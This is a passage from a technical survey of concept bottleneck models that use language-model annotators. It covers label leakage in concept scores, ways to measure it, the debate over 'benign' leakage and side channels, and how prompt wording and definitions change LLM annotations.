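On the faces, every model predicted gender with an F1 of at least 0.95, but the concept AUCs of the four machine-annotated models were between 0.32 and 0.51, so their scores were almost useless as measurements of the named concepts. Machine annotation can't be the only cause of leakage, because the model trained on human labels also had a LEAK of 0.41, most of it from "big lips" and "bald". All five models also predicted gender better from their 39 scores than a linear classifier did from the 39 true values, which means that the scores contained information from the pictures that the 39 concepts didn't cover.

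The prompt probably explains LLaVA's LEAK of 0.99, because it named the picture's true class before asking about the concept. On CelebA, it told the annotator the person's gender and then asked whether the person had, for example, a moustache. This is a direct case of the label-in-the-prompt mistake, and the model trained on those answers repeated it on new pictures. The 0.99 needs some caution. A LEAK that high requires the fitted classifiers to reach an average F1 of at least 0.99, yet the model's own F1 on gender was 0.95, so the two numbers must come from somewhat different set-ups.

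VLG-CBM's 0.92 is harder to explain. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, report that VLG-CBM's annotation normally depends on the picture's class, which leaks class information. But Debole and colleagues gave both genders the same list of concepts, which may have changed how the annotation worked.

A low LEAK doesn't mean that scores match the concepts they are named after. On the bird data, the Label-free CBM had a LEAK of 0.01 but a concept AUC of 0.25. It still predicted the species almost as well as the model trained on true labels, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.69. LEAK was low because the true bird attributes predict the species so well that poor scores can hardly beat them, and the resulting negative gaps count as 0.

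Many of the AUCs are well below 0.5, and Debole and colleagues do not explain why. The scores may run in the wrong direction for most concepts, in which case a head could still use them by giving them weights with the opposite sign, or the study may have matched scores to concepts incorrectly. I would treat the AUCs as evidence of a mismatch and not rely on their exact size.

### Checks that need no human labels

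All of the measures so far require true concept values, which a text bottleneck usually lacks. Several cheaper checks avoid this.

The oldest method is to keep only concepts that should be irrelevant and see how well the head still predicts. If scores for parking and opening hours alone predicted the star rating well, either these things matter more to diners than expected or the scores contain other information about the rating. This only works if we know which concepts are irrelevant, and it can't distinguish a surprising but real correlation from a leak. For text, we could narrow it down by using only reviews with no words related to parking. Any parking score other than "not applicable" would then be a mistake, and mistakes that vary with the star rating would be task leakage.

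A harsher test replaces the concepts with nonsense. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) used strings of random letters as concepts, and then terms from Roman law, and still got more than 85% accuracy on a set of 100 kinds of object. In these models, the concept scores are a linear function of the picture's internal representation, *W*₁*x*, and the head is linear too, so the prediction is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Since *W*₂*W*₁ is just another matrix, the model amounts to an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are called. The random mixtures that Schmalwasser and colleagues studied also predict well. On a task with 100 classes, bottlenecks with real concept lists did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

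Such a check shows whether good predictions are evidence for the concepts, but it provides little evidence about any individual score. It would probably also be too easy for GPT-4 with hard answers, because GPT-4 would answer "no" almost every time it was asked whether a review concerns "jurisprudentes", and a constant score can't leak label information. An irrelevant concept that GPT-4 finds plausible makes a better control.

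*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for soft scores that replaces each score a user might correct with a standard value for the model's own yes/no answer. The answers stay the same, so a head that uses only the answers should predict as well as before. The task was to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. On the robots whose scores were replaced, a Label-free CBM lost between 5 and 11 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the concept list. Replacing the same scores with the true values lowered its accuracy by between 5 and 15 points, so most of that loss came from removing the fine differences between scores. A standard bottleneck trained on true concept labels lost no accuracy when its scores were replaced with its own answers.

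The check is harder to interpret for more complex designs. Two models that represent each concept as a vector lost 15 to 18 points even when trained on true labels, perhaps because the replacement swaps the whole vector. For a text bottleneck that uses hard scores, the replacement changes nothing, so the model always passes. The check therefore can't detect a halo effect that has turned a "no" into a "yes".

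Skirzyński and colleagues also calculated Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores for four designs. One design had the lowest task leakage, 0.002, because it predicts the label directly from the picture and doesn't use its concept scores until somebody corrects a concept.

The last approach limits how many concepts a prediction may use. De Santis, Tong and colleagues describe one such measure, the Number of Effective Concepts, and extend it to individual decisions. They argue that hidden hints add up over a long list of concepts, and that an explanation is of little use if its top concepts contribute much less than the rest combined. In the irrelevant-concepts example, a head limited to five concepts could guess the label correctly only 61% of the time. If a model's accuracy collapses under a limit, the model probably depended on many weak signals, although those signals could be real rather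 than leaked. A limit does not help when a single score leaks heavily, as the sentiment annotator's food score does.

### What exists for text

None of the experiments in this section measured leakage in scores that a language model gave to texts. Parisini and colleagues used images and tables of numbers, and the other five studies reported results on images. Skirzyński and colleagues can also generate their robots as written descriptions at three levels of difficulty, but they report results only for the images.

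Part of the reason is a shortage of suitable data. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets in 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020. The bird photographs appeared in 72 of them, and CEBaB, the restaurant reviews, appeared in four. CEBaB was the only text collection among the ten most common datasets. It has human concept labels and star ratings, so anyone could calculate every measure described here for GPT-4's scores on it. But its four concepts are too few to show how small leaks add up, and its labels are too coarse to rule out the false alarm about graded concepts.

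Small samples would also make estimates of mutual information too high, because chance patterns count as information. With 100 reviews, a score of +1, 0 or −1 that has nothing to do with a five-star rating would appear to give about 0.06 bits on average, about as much as the near-perfect annotator really leaks. Subtracting the figure for the human labels removes most of this error, because their estimate is too high for the same reason. But the formulas count negative differences as 0, so chance differences alone still give a positive average. A researcher can estimate this average by repeatedly shuffling the star ratings among reviews with the same human food label and recalculating the leakage. This keeps the real link between food and rating but breaks any other link between the score and the rating.

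## Is hidden label information always a defect?

In the invented restaurant review, the wrong +1 for ambiance improved the prediction because it reflected the reviewer's plan to come back, which none of the four concepts covers. Most researchers who write about leakage want to remove it. Others argue that a useful model needs some leakage, as long as it stays in the right place.

### The case against leakage

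A reader who sees +1 for ambiance will conclude that the reviewer liked the room. The head's sum is still correct, but the reader can't use it to reconstruct why the model predicted 3.8 stars. People choose a bottleneck largely to get that explanation. Parisini and colleagues worry about leakage because concept models look promising for high-risk decisions, where somebody has to check the reasoning.

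Leakage also makes interventions unpredictable. A user who corrects the ambiance score to 0 makes the prediction worse. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a much larger effect of this kind on small pictures of clothes and accessories. Their eight concepts were broad categories such as "tops", which can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover, so a linear head got only 60% of the pictures right even with the true concept values. An ordinary concept bottleneck with soft scores got 91.19%. When the researchers replaced its scores with the true values, its accuracy fell to about 60%, so the other 31 points must have come from leakage.

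Finally, leaked information may be a shortcut that fails on new data. An annotator that infers ambiance from the reviewer's good mood will help the head on ordinary diners' reviews, where mood and stars go together, but will do badly on a critic who writes drily about restaurants she admires. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied how leakage can make interventions much less effective on inputs unlike the training data.

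### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage can be harmful but doesn't have to be. The argument starts from the claim that concept lists are usually incomplete. A list is complete if the input adds almost no information about the task label once the concepts are known, or *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *Y* is the label, *X* the input and *C* the true concepts. Annotating many concepts is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. Lists generated by language models have gaps too, since the image models that use them still tend to predict worse than ordinary networks.

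If the concept list is incomplete, a model that uses only the concepts will be inaccurate. *Chat-CBM* (2025), which presents a design for images with a language model as the prediction head, reports that the head avoids leakage by reasoning from the meaning of the concepts but struggles to make up for concepts that contain too little information about the label. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, and cites user studies in support. On that assumption, the missing information has to reach the head by some route other than the true concepts.

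Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose we can split the bottleneck's representation of each concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ, into a part *C̄*ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder *R*ᵢ that it leaves alone. *R* stands for all the remainders together, and the subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*.

- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)
- Localization: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ)

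Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localization means that the part an intervention changes adds as much information about the label, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. In the restaurant review, a remainder would hold the reviewer's plan to return, and the part for ambiance would hold only what the reviewer thought of the room. Under the minimality standard of Almudévar and colleagues, a concept's score could not contain such a remainder.

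To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

𝓛_int = average of ℓ(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)

ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction, and *C* := *c* means that every concept is set to its true value before the head predicts. The concept parts then contain only true values, so the model can lower this penalty only by storing the missing information in the remainders. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising 𝓛_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency if interventions don't change the remainders and the head is flexible enough.

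There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that neural networks prefer simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler than storing it a second time elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, a network trained with 𝓛_int, but without any term that rewarded accurate concept scores, still developed units that matched their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79%.

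### The test on bird photographs

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, keeping a random quarter of the 28 attribute groups. This left 22 concepts for identifying 200 species. The leaky model had these 22 concept scores plus 500 free units that could hold any information from the picture, and its training included 𝓛_int. For comparison, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a head on the true concept values alone, which minimises leakage.

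| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Top-five weights shared with a non-leaky model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest weights for each species in two models and counted how many were on both lists. The 4.45 is the overlap between two non-leaky models that differ only in their random starting values. If the leaky model's five units were chosen at random from all 522, the overlap would be about 0.05. A leaky model without 𝓛_int reached only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the well-trained leaky model less interpretable.

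The accuracy result is strong, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only the five largest weights, and 500 small ones can together outweigh them. The free units also have no fixed range, so a small weight may multiply a large value. The leaky model was right on at least a quarter more of the pictures than the non-leaky one, although their concept scores were about equally good. The 22 scores probably don't explain the leaky model's answers for many of those additional pictures.

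Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions. He seems to confuse the prediction with the label. The scores of a non-leaky model with a linear head completely explain its predictions, including the wrong ones, though they can't explain why the bird belongs to its species. Someone auditing the model needs the explanation of the prediction, and leakage removes part of it.

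Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcuts a legitimate worry but sets them aside because any neural network can learn them. That is true, but in a concept bottleneck the shortcut is labeled with the name of a concept, so a reader has less reason to look for it.

### Corrections that still do harm

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that the two conditions don't guarantee helpful interventions. In the cases it constructs, localization holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount, yet correcting the concept scores can raise the error by any amount. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already written that benign leakage is necessary but not enough, because the head must also use the concepts properly.

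The harm arises because the head learns from scores and free units together, but a correction changes only the scores. Suppose a model gives the food +1 in a review that complains about it, and a free unit has learned to subtract 2 stars in such cases. With the earlier starting value of 3.2 and a weight of 1.0 on food, the prediction is 3.2 + 1.0 − 2.0 = 2.2, the same as with the correct food score of −1 and no free unit. If a user changes the food score to −1, the free unit still subtracts 2 and the prediction drops to 0.2 stars.

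Verghese and colleagues then trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With 𝓛_int, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the predictions were worse than with no correction. That share fell to 51.4% when the researchers added a second training term that penalises any single correction that raises the error. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

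Most of these setbacks were small. With 𝓛_int alone, the error at the worst point during correction rose by 0.0054 on average, about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase from correcting every concept in models without either term. The harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the species. Users will seldom correct all 50 concepts, so the error after partial correction matters more in practice than the error after full correction.

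### Does the argument apply to language-model scores?

None of these experiments used scores from a language model. What follows is an inference from how text bottlenecks work.

In a system like the Text Bottleneck Model, an intervention replaces the only number a concept has, so there is no remainder *R* to hold extra information, and *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) is 0. Sufficiency therefore requires a complete concept list, and a model with a complete list doesn't need leakage. Correcting the ambiance score also deletes any information about a plan to return that had leaked into it. If the user corrects only one score, any information that leaked into the others remains, but the user can't tell which scores contain it.

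Image models with one number per concept behave as this reasoning predicts. The clothing model of Kalampalikis and colleagues lost its extra accuracy when they corrected the scores. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that one-number models trained with 𝓛_int were more accurate than the non-leaky model before any intervention, but lost accuracy as concepts were corrected. All of these models used soft scores. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that hard scores, which the Text Bottleneck Model uses, leak less.

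The training term doesn't help either, because nobody trains GPT-4 on the star ratings. When human concept scores replace all of GPT-4's scores, minimising 𝓛_int trains only the head, using the human scores as input. Koh and colleagues called this independent training, and it needs the human annotations that the language model was supposed to make unnecessary.

The claim that concept lists are incomplete is also weaker for text, because it rests largely on the cost of annotation, which a language model greatly reduces. Adding a concept for whether the reviewer intends to return would make the missing information visible to a reader. Some gaps will remain because not everything relevant to a label can be named in a prompt. *AnyBottle* (2026) automates this kind of repair on six image and two text datasets. In each round, it uses a black-box model to find where the bottleneck still fails, then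 adds the concept that best explains those failures.

A broad concept such as "overall impression" could also serve as a remainder, since correcting the food score would not change it. It would be harmless only if the overall impression did not influence the food score, which the halo effect makes doubtful. Like "Overall Restaurant Quality", it would also take weight away from the specific concepts.

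### Side channels

A side channel supplies missing information more explicitly, through a second route from the input to the prediction that bypasses the concepts, as the 500 free units do. For the restaurant review, the four concepts might contribute 3.3 stars and the side channel another 0.5. A reader would know the size of the side channel's contribution but not what it means, and correcting the ambiance score wouldn't change the 0.5.

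On the clothing pictures, Kalampalikis and colleagues' own model, which also limits the concepts that can affect each class, reached 57.10% accuracy without a side channel and 92.43% with one, compared with 92.68% for an ordinary network. The side channel mostly supplied information that the concepts lacked. Its values varied a lot for T-shirts and shirts, which the eight concepts can't separate, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. To keep the model from relying too much on the channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues switched it off at random during training. They also measured the concepts' share of the model's total predictive contribution and recommend keeping that share above one half.

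*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a simpler measure, the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel is off. The restaurant review's prediction rounds to 4 stars with the channel and 3 without it, so this review would count as dependent on the channel. If a researcher checks 1,000 randomly chosen reviews, the measured share will be within 5 percentage points of the true share at least 98% of the time.

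For text, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) uses a side channel only during training, to judge whether the concept list is complete. Its system, CT-CBM, starts from an existing text classifier such as BERT. A language model with nine billion parameters proposes concepts and labels the texts, and a small layer on top of the classifier learns to detect the concepts. After each addition to the list, CT-CBM trains one version with a side channel and one without. When the version without it reaches at least 95% of the other's performance, CT-CBM stops adding concepts and removes the side channel, so the final model predicts from the concepts alone.

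Bhan and colleagues first used a different stopping rule, described in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). They divided the size of the side channel's contribution to each decision by the combined size of all the contributions, and stopped training when the average share no longer fell.

With 12 to 18 concepts, CT-CBM came within half a percentage point of plain BERT, or beat it, on four of five datasets, including news topics and contract clauses. On medical abstracts it got 56.7%, against 62.7% for BERT. Correcting four concepts per text raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on the news topics and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres. Corrections therefore help a little, which would be unlikely if the scores were useful mainly because of leakage.

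CT-CBM's stopping rule can accept an incomplete list of concepts if the concept scores already leak the label, because the side channel then has nothing to add. In the clothing experiment, the ordinary concept bottleneck got 91.19% without a side channel and 91.02% with one, so the rule would have accepted the eight concepts as complete, although their true values support only 60%. CT-CBM's concept layer is open to the same problem because it learns from the task label as well as the concept labels. On a dataset with human concept scores, such as CEBaB, a researcher could avoid the problem by fitting the version without a side channel on the human scores, which the classifier can't have influenced.

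## How much do the prompt's wording and definitions matter?

Every score in a text bottleneck is a language model's answer to a question that a person or GPT-4 wrote into the prompt, and different wording might have produced a different score. A different score is a fault if the new wording only paraphrases the old, because the rules for assigning a score are the same. A new definition changes the rules, so it should change the scores of exactly those texts on which the old and new rules disagree.

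In the invented restaurant review, ambiance means the look and feel of the room apart from the noise. "What does the review say about the room, apart from the noise?" and "Leaving noise aside, how does the reviewer describe the room?" should both get a score of 0, because the reviewer mentions only the noise when describing the room. If the definition included noise, the correct score would be −1, because diners have to shout.

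Suppose 150 of 1,000 reviews complain about noise and don't mention the room in any other way. A good annotator changes no scores after a paraphrase and 150 scores when the definition of ambiance expands to include noise. Another annotator might always count noise as part of ambiance, whatever the definition. It changes no scores in either case, so it looks reliable, but it is wrong about 150 reviews under the narrow definition. A third might react to surface wording and change 150 scores whenever anyone rewords the question. A researcher who only swapped definitions could not tell this annotator from the good one.

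### Competing definitions of one concept

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) ran both comparisons on six concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways. They collected 25 published definitions, five for protest and four each for assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. They also wrote two paraphrases each of seven definitions, which made 39 prompts, and kept the rest of the prompt the same for each concept. Three language models labelled every text as included, excluded or, if it lacked a fact the definition requires, indeterminate.

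Definition sensitivity is the share of texts that get different labels under two competing definitions, averaged over all pairs of definitions. The paraphrase floor is the same share for two wordings of one definition. Each cell below gives the sensitivity, then the floor, as percentages of texts.

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
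| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |

A new definition always changed more labels than a paraphrase did, between 1.8 and 7.0 times as many. The size of the effect depends on the texts. The researchers deliberately included borderline cases of protest and assassination, and they reused the assassination texts for terrorism. They drew the hate speech texts at random, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change. Sonnet's result on fake news is an artefact. The texts were single sentences without the facts that the definitions require, and Sonnet gave whole batches of 50 texts the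 same label. When it labelled one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

Excluding hate speech and Sonnet's fake-news labels, paraphrasing the prompt changed between 5% and 15% of the labels, which is a lot for a change that should have no effect. Some of these changes may not be due to the wording, at least for Sonnet. In a small test that repeated the same prompts, Sonnet also changed 5% of its protest labels and 12% of its assassination labels.

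High sensitivity shows that the definition affected the labels, but the models could still have changed the wrong ones. Mamaev and colleagues give four examples in which all three models changed the right label. In one, about a dozen people protested outside a high school. The models included the text under a definition that requires three participants and excluded it under one that requires 50, giving that minimum as the reason. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often models change the right labels.

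Two comparisons are more systematic. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, narrowed its definition between 2021 and 2024, for example by dropping labour strikes. Under the new definition, Gemma changed 264 labels from included to excluded and only 10 the other way, and the other two models' changes were similarly lopsided. The researchers also compared two definitions of assassination that differ only in whether the target has to die. Every text that meets the strict definition also meets the broad one, so a model that includes a text under the strict definition should also include it under the broad one. The models did so for 90.4% to 95.5% of these texts. For the rest, a model's two labels contradict each other, which can be detected without human labels. The same check would work for a concept bottleneck, since a review that gets "yes" for "the food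 was excellent" should also get "yes" for "the food was good".

Mamaev and colleagues did not measure whether the labels were correct, but they cite two studies that suggest models sometimes rely on their own notions of categories. Every method tested by He and colleagues did very badly, with a weighted F1 below 0.20, when each category's name was paired with another category's definition. Halterman and Keith found that after they had removed the other parts of a set of instructions, removing the definitions too improved accuracy.

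These findings are compatible if models follow a definition that makes a name's usual meaning more precise, such as one that sets a minimum crowd size, but struggle with one that contradicts it. The word "ambiance" ordinarily covers noise, so GPT-4 has to override the usual meaning when the concept's description excludes noise, and it may not always do so. Calling the concept "décor" would remove most of the conflict.

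### Twenty ways to ask the same question

The paraphrase floor comes from only three wordings per definition. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* used 20 wordings for each of two tasks, ten formal and ten conversational, with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. It measured inter-prompt reliability as the share of texts that two prompts label the same way, for all 190 pairs of prompts.

One task, which the study treats as interpretive, was to sort 500 questions by type of answer, such as a number, a person or a description. GPT-4o mini was right 80.8% of the time with a prompt that began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", but only 54.6% of the time with one that asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Llama's accuracy ranged from 39.2% to 75.6% across prompts. With GPT-4o mini, pairs of prompts produced the same label for about 71%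 of the questions on average, and some pairs matched much less often.

The other task was to rate 1,200 political statements on six grades from true to "pants on fire", the fact-checking site PolitiFact's term for a ridiculous falsehood. The study counts this as fact-based because the model has to use what it knows. The wording seemed to make almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's score for closeness to the correct grade, where 1 is a perfect match, stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 for all 20 prompts. The study concludes that factual knowledge keeps labels stable when the wording changes.

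The evidence for this is weak. The closeness score gives partial credit for near misses. Llama averaged 0.709, but a model that rated every statement "half true" would get 0.70 on this set if the six grades are equally spaced. When only exact matches count, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the statements, which is no better than on the question task, although agreement varied less from pair to pair.

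The two tasks also differed in how much the prompts explained. The prompts for rating statements defined each grade in a sentence, while those for sorting questions only listed the category names, so it was unclear, for example, how "entity" differed from "description". The missing definitions could account for much of the instability in the interpretive sorting task. If so, the result is still relevant to bottlenecks, because a concept list with bare names such as "ambiance" also lacks definitions.

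### When a paraphrase does more than a new concept

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, looked at how individual changes to a sentence affect an answer. They had a language model compare two business plans, one for a children's clothing subscription and one for sustainable clothes aimed at millennials. The original prompt asked which was more likely to succeed "from your viewpoint as an investor in this startup". The other four wordings preserved the meaning:

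- One replaced the nouns with pronouns, as in "which one".
- One replaced "likely to succeed" with "probable to succeed".
- One used a noun, "has the greater likelihood of success".
- One moved the question to the front and the investor to the end.

The model answered each version 20 times, and the researchers compared how strongly it favoured one plan. The synonym made a difference of about 3 percentage points, which is within chance. The noun version differed from the original by 16.5 points. The version with the question at the front differed from the other wordings by 8 to 28 points.

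They also changed the concept. Asking which plan was the better idea, instead of which was more likely to succeed, changed the result by 0.3 points. Asking which was better written changed it by 12 to 13 points. For this pair of plans, that was a smaller change than the noun version caused, even though the noun version was only a paraphrase.

These results come from a single pair of plans, and the 20 repeats only make the measurements for that pair more precise. Wording could matter much less for other pairs, particularly if one plan were obviously better. The small effects of a new concept might also be correct, since the plan that is more likely to succeed may well be the better idea.

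Phrases that seem unrelated to the concept can matter even more. When Camuffo and colleagues replaced the investor's viewpoint with an environmental activist's, the result changed by 69 points, although both versions asked which plan was more likely to succeed. The model may have read the question as asking which plan an activist would prefer. Similarly, opening a scoring prompt with "You are a restaurant critic" might make the scores harsher.

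### Sixty-four prompts and the texts that divide people

Changing a prompt's wording changes the probability that a language model assigns to each possible answer. For "The lamb was superb", a rewording might lower the probability of a positive food score from 0.98 to 0.88, and the score would still be +1. For "The lamb was decent for the price", the same rewording might lower it from 0.55 to 0.45, and a hard score would change. We should therefore expect different wordings to produce different scores mostly for texts that are hard to judge.

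Nakamura and colleagues tested this expectation, alongside their comparison of agreement between models and people. Their prompt had six optional parts:

- a role for the model
- a definition of the concept
- rules for classifying texts
- a list of related terms
- a description of the study and its data
- an instruction to reason step by step

Including or omitting each of the six parts gives 2⁶ = 64 prompts. The prompts differ in content as well as wording, because a prompt without the rules contains less information than one with them. Seven open models labelled the texts from the 14 political science studies using all 64 prompts.

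They measured disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of prompts that produce a "yes" for a text. This is the chance that two prompts picked at random produce different answers. It is 0 if all the prompts produce the same answer and 0.5 if they split evenly.

The chance of prompts disagreeing with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, on the studies where people agreed relatively well, averaged 4.1% for texts that all three human coders labelled alike and 16.5% for texts that divided them. Five other models showed a similar pattern, including on the studies where people agreed less. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest of the seven. Its prompts disagreed 17% to 22% of the time whether or not people did, so its sensitivity to the prompt doesn't indicate which texts are difficult.

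For most recent models, comparing answers across several prompts is thus an easy way to find texts that a person should read. But answers sometimes differed even on undisputed texts, and some disputed texts got the same answer with nearly every prompt, so careful readers may still contest a score that stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

Nakamura and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to agreement with people. Classification rules added about 3 percentage points, the list of related terms 1.6, the role 1.3 and the definition 0.6. The rules largely restated the definition as "yes" and "no" cases and often remained in prompts without it, which might explain why the definition added so little. The models might also have already known what the concepts meant.

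Better rules can matter far more when a concept is badly specified. In one of the 14 studies, annotators judged whether an adviser's remarks in a Cold War crisis focused on the adversary's politics rather than on military matters. With the original instructions, Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders was only about 0.27. The researchers then wrote a longer version with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose to 0.64, and alpha between several of the recent models and the human coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so detailed instructions may confuse weaker annotators while helping capable ones.

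### The concept record is part of the model

None of these studies used a concept bottleneck, but the consequences for one follow from its design. In the Text Bottleneck Model, the head learns its weights from scores that GPT-4 produced with one version of each concept's record. Editing a record afterward changes how GPT-4 scores the text but leaves the weights as they were.

A user who finds the ambiance record clumsy might shorten its question to "What does the review say about the atmosphere?" GPT-4 might then count the shouting in the invented review and score ambiance at −1 instead of 0.

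| Concept | Weight | Score, old record | Score, new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.0 | +1 | +1 |
| Service | 0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Noise | 0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Ambiance | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| **Predicted stars** | | **3.3** | **2.8** |

The new score is correct if "atmosphere" includes noise, so comparing it with human scores for the new question would reveal no error. The prediction is still wrong, because the head learned the weight of 0.5 for the look and feel of the room. One complaint about noise now lowers the predicted rating by 0.8 stars, 0.3 through the noise score and 0.5 through the ambiance score.

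If the same happens in the 150 noisy reviews out of 1,000, each of those predictions is off by half a star, but the average prediction falls by only 0.075 stars, which a user could easily overlook. To repair the model, the user has to score the training texts again with the new record, which takes 250 judgements for one concept, and then refit the head. The weight on noise will probably change too, because two concepts now share the same complaints. The explanation of a review can therefore change even if all its scores stay the same.

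A real paraphrase should not change any scores, but the floors that Mamaev and colleagues measured suggest that it will change some. If the floor is 10% and changes in different concepts are independent, rewording all four questions in the restaurant example would change at least one score in 34% of reviews (1 − 0.9⁴). With 30 concepts, it would do so in 96%. In practice the changes would be concentrated in ambiguous reviews, so fewer reviews would be affected, but each would have more changed scores.

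The effect of a changed score on the prediction depends on the concept's weight, so the floor is more useful in stars than in per cent. If a paraphrase changes 10% of a concept's scores by one step, predictions move by an average of 0.1 stars for food and 0.03 for noise. A user can measure the floor for each concept with two paraphrases of its question and a few hundred reviews, without human labels.

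### Letting the wordings vote

Asking the question in several ways and taking the most common answer can reduce the dependence on wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* tried this on a question-sorting task. Two sets of labels from GPT-4o mini agreed on about 71% of the questions when each set came from a single prompt, nearly 90% when each came from a vote among five prompts, and about 95% with ten prompts. Using ten prompts also raised accuracy by roughly 9%, at ten times the cost.

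The agreement figures may be somewhat too high. The study had only 20 prompts, and if it drew the groups at random from these, two groups of ten would share five prompts on average. One researcher wrote all the prompts, so they probably vary less than prompts by different people would. The study did not test voting on the political statements, where the models were often wrong with every wording.

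For the restaurant review, suppose five wordings of the ambiance question, all of which exclude noise, produce the scores 0, 0, 0, −1 and +1. The −1 comes from the shouting and the +1 from the reviewer's plan to return. A majority vote gives 0 and a prediction of 3.3 stars, whereas a single wording could have given 2.8 or 3.8. But if the reviewer's contentment led three of the five wordings to produce +1, the vote would be +1 every time. Voting removes errors that vary between wordings but makes shared errors look more certain. Storing the split as well as the winning answer helps distinguish a 3 to 2 vote from a 5 to 0 vote.

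The prompt wordings used in a vote should also share one definition of the concept. If two wordings define ambiance to include noise and three don't, the winning score for a loud restaurant depends on how many of each the designer wrote, and that score doesn't measure either concept.

Choosing the single wording that predicts best takes less compute than voting but is riskier. Camuffo and colleagues compare trying prompts until the results look right to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until it yields a significant result. In a bottleneck, the risk is task leakage. If wrong scores like the +1 for ambiance improve the predictions in many reviews, a designer who picks the wording with the lowest prediction error may pick the one that measures ambiance worst. Choosing the wording that agrees best with human concept scores avoids this problem, but requires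 people to produce those scores.

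## What do scoring format, sampling and model version change?

After settling on the wording of a concept's question, a designer still has to decide which answers the language model may give, how to turn its reply into a number, and how many concepts to put in one call. The company that hosts the model also affects the scores by deciding when to replace it with a newer version.

### The answer scale

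A "no" to a yes/no question can mean that the text contradicts the concept or that it doesn't mention it. Suppose the question is "Is the room pleasant?" and that, of 1,000 invented reviews, 150 praise the room (averaging 4.5 stars), 50 complain about it (2.5 stars) and 800 don't mention it (4.0 stars). The annotator answers "no" for the last two groups, and these 850 reviews average 3.9 stars because nearly all of them don't mention the room. The head's weight is then about 0.6 stars, although reviews that praise the room average 2 stars more than reviews that complain about it.

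Adding the answer "not mentioned" solves this only if the answers are encoded suitably. The Text Bottleneck Model encodes them as +1, 0 and −1, which forces praise and complaint to have equal and opposite effects, about 0.8 stars each in this example. With separate columns for praise and complaint, the head learns the correct values of +0.5 and −1.5.

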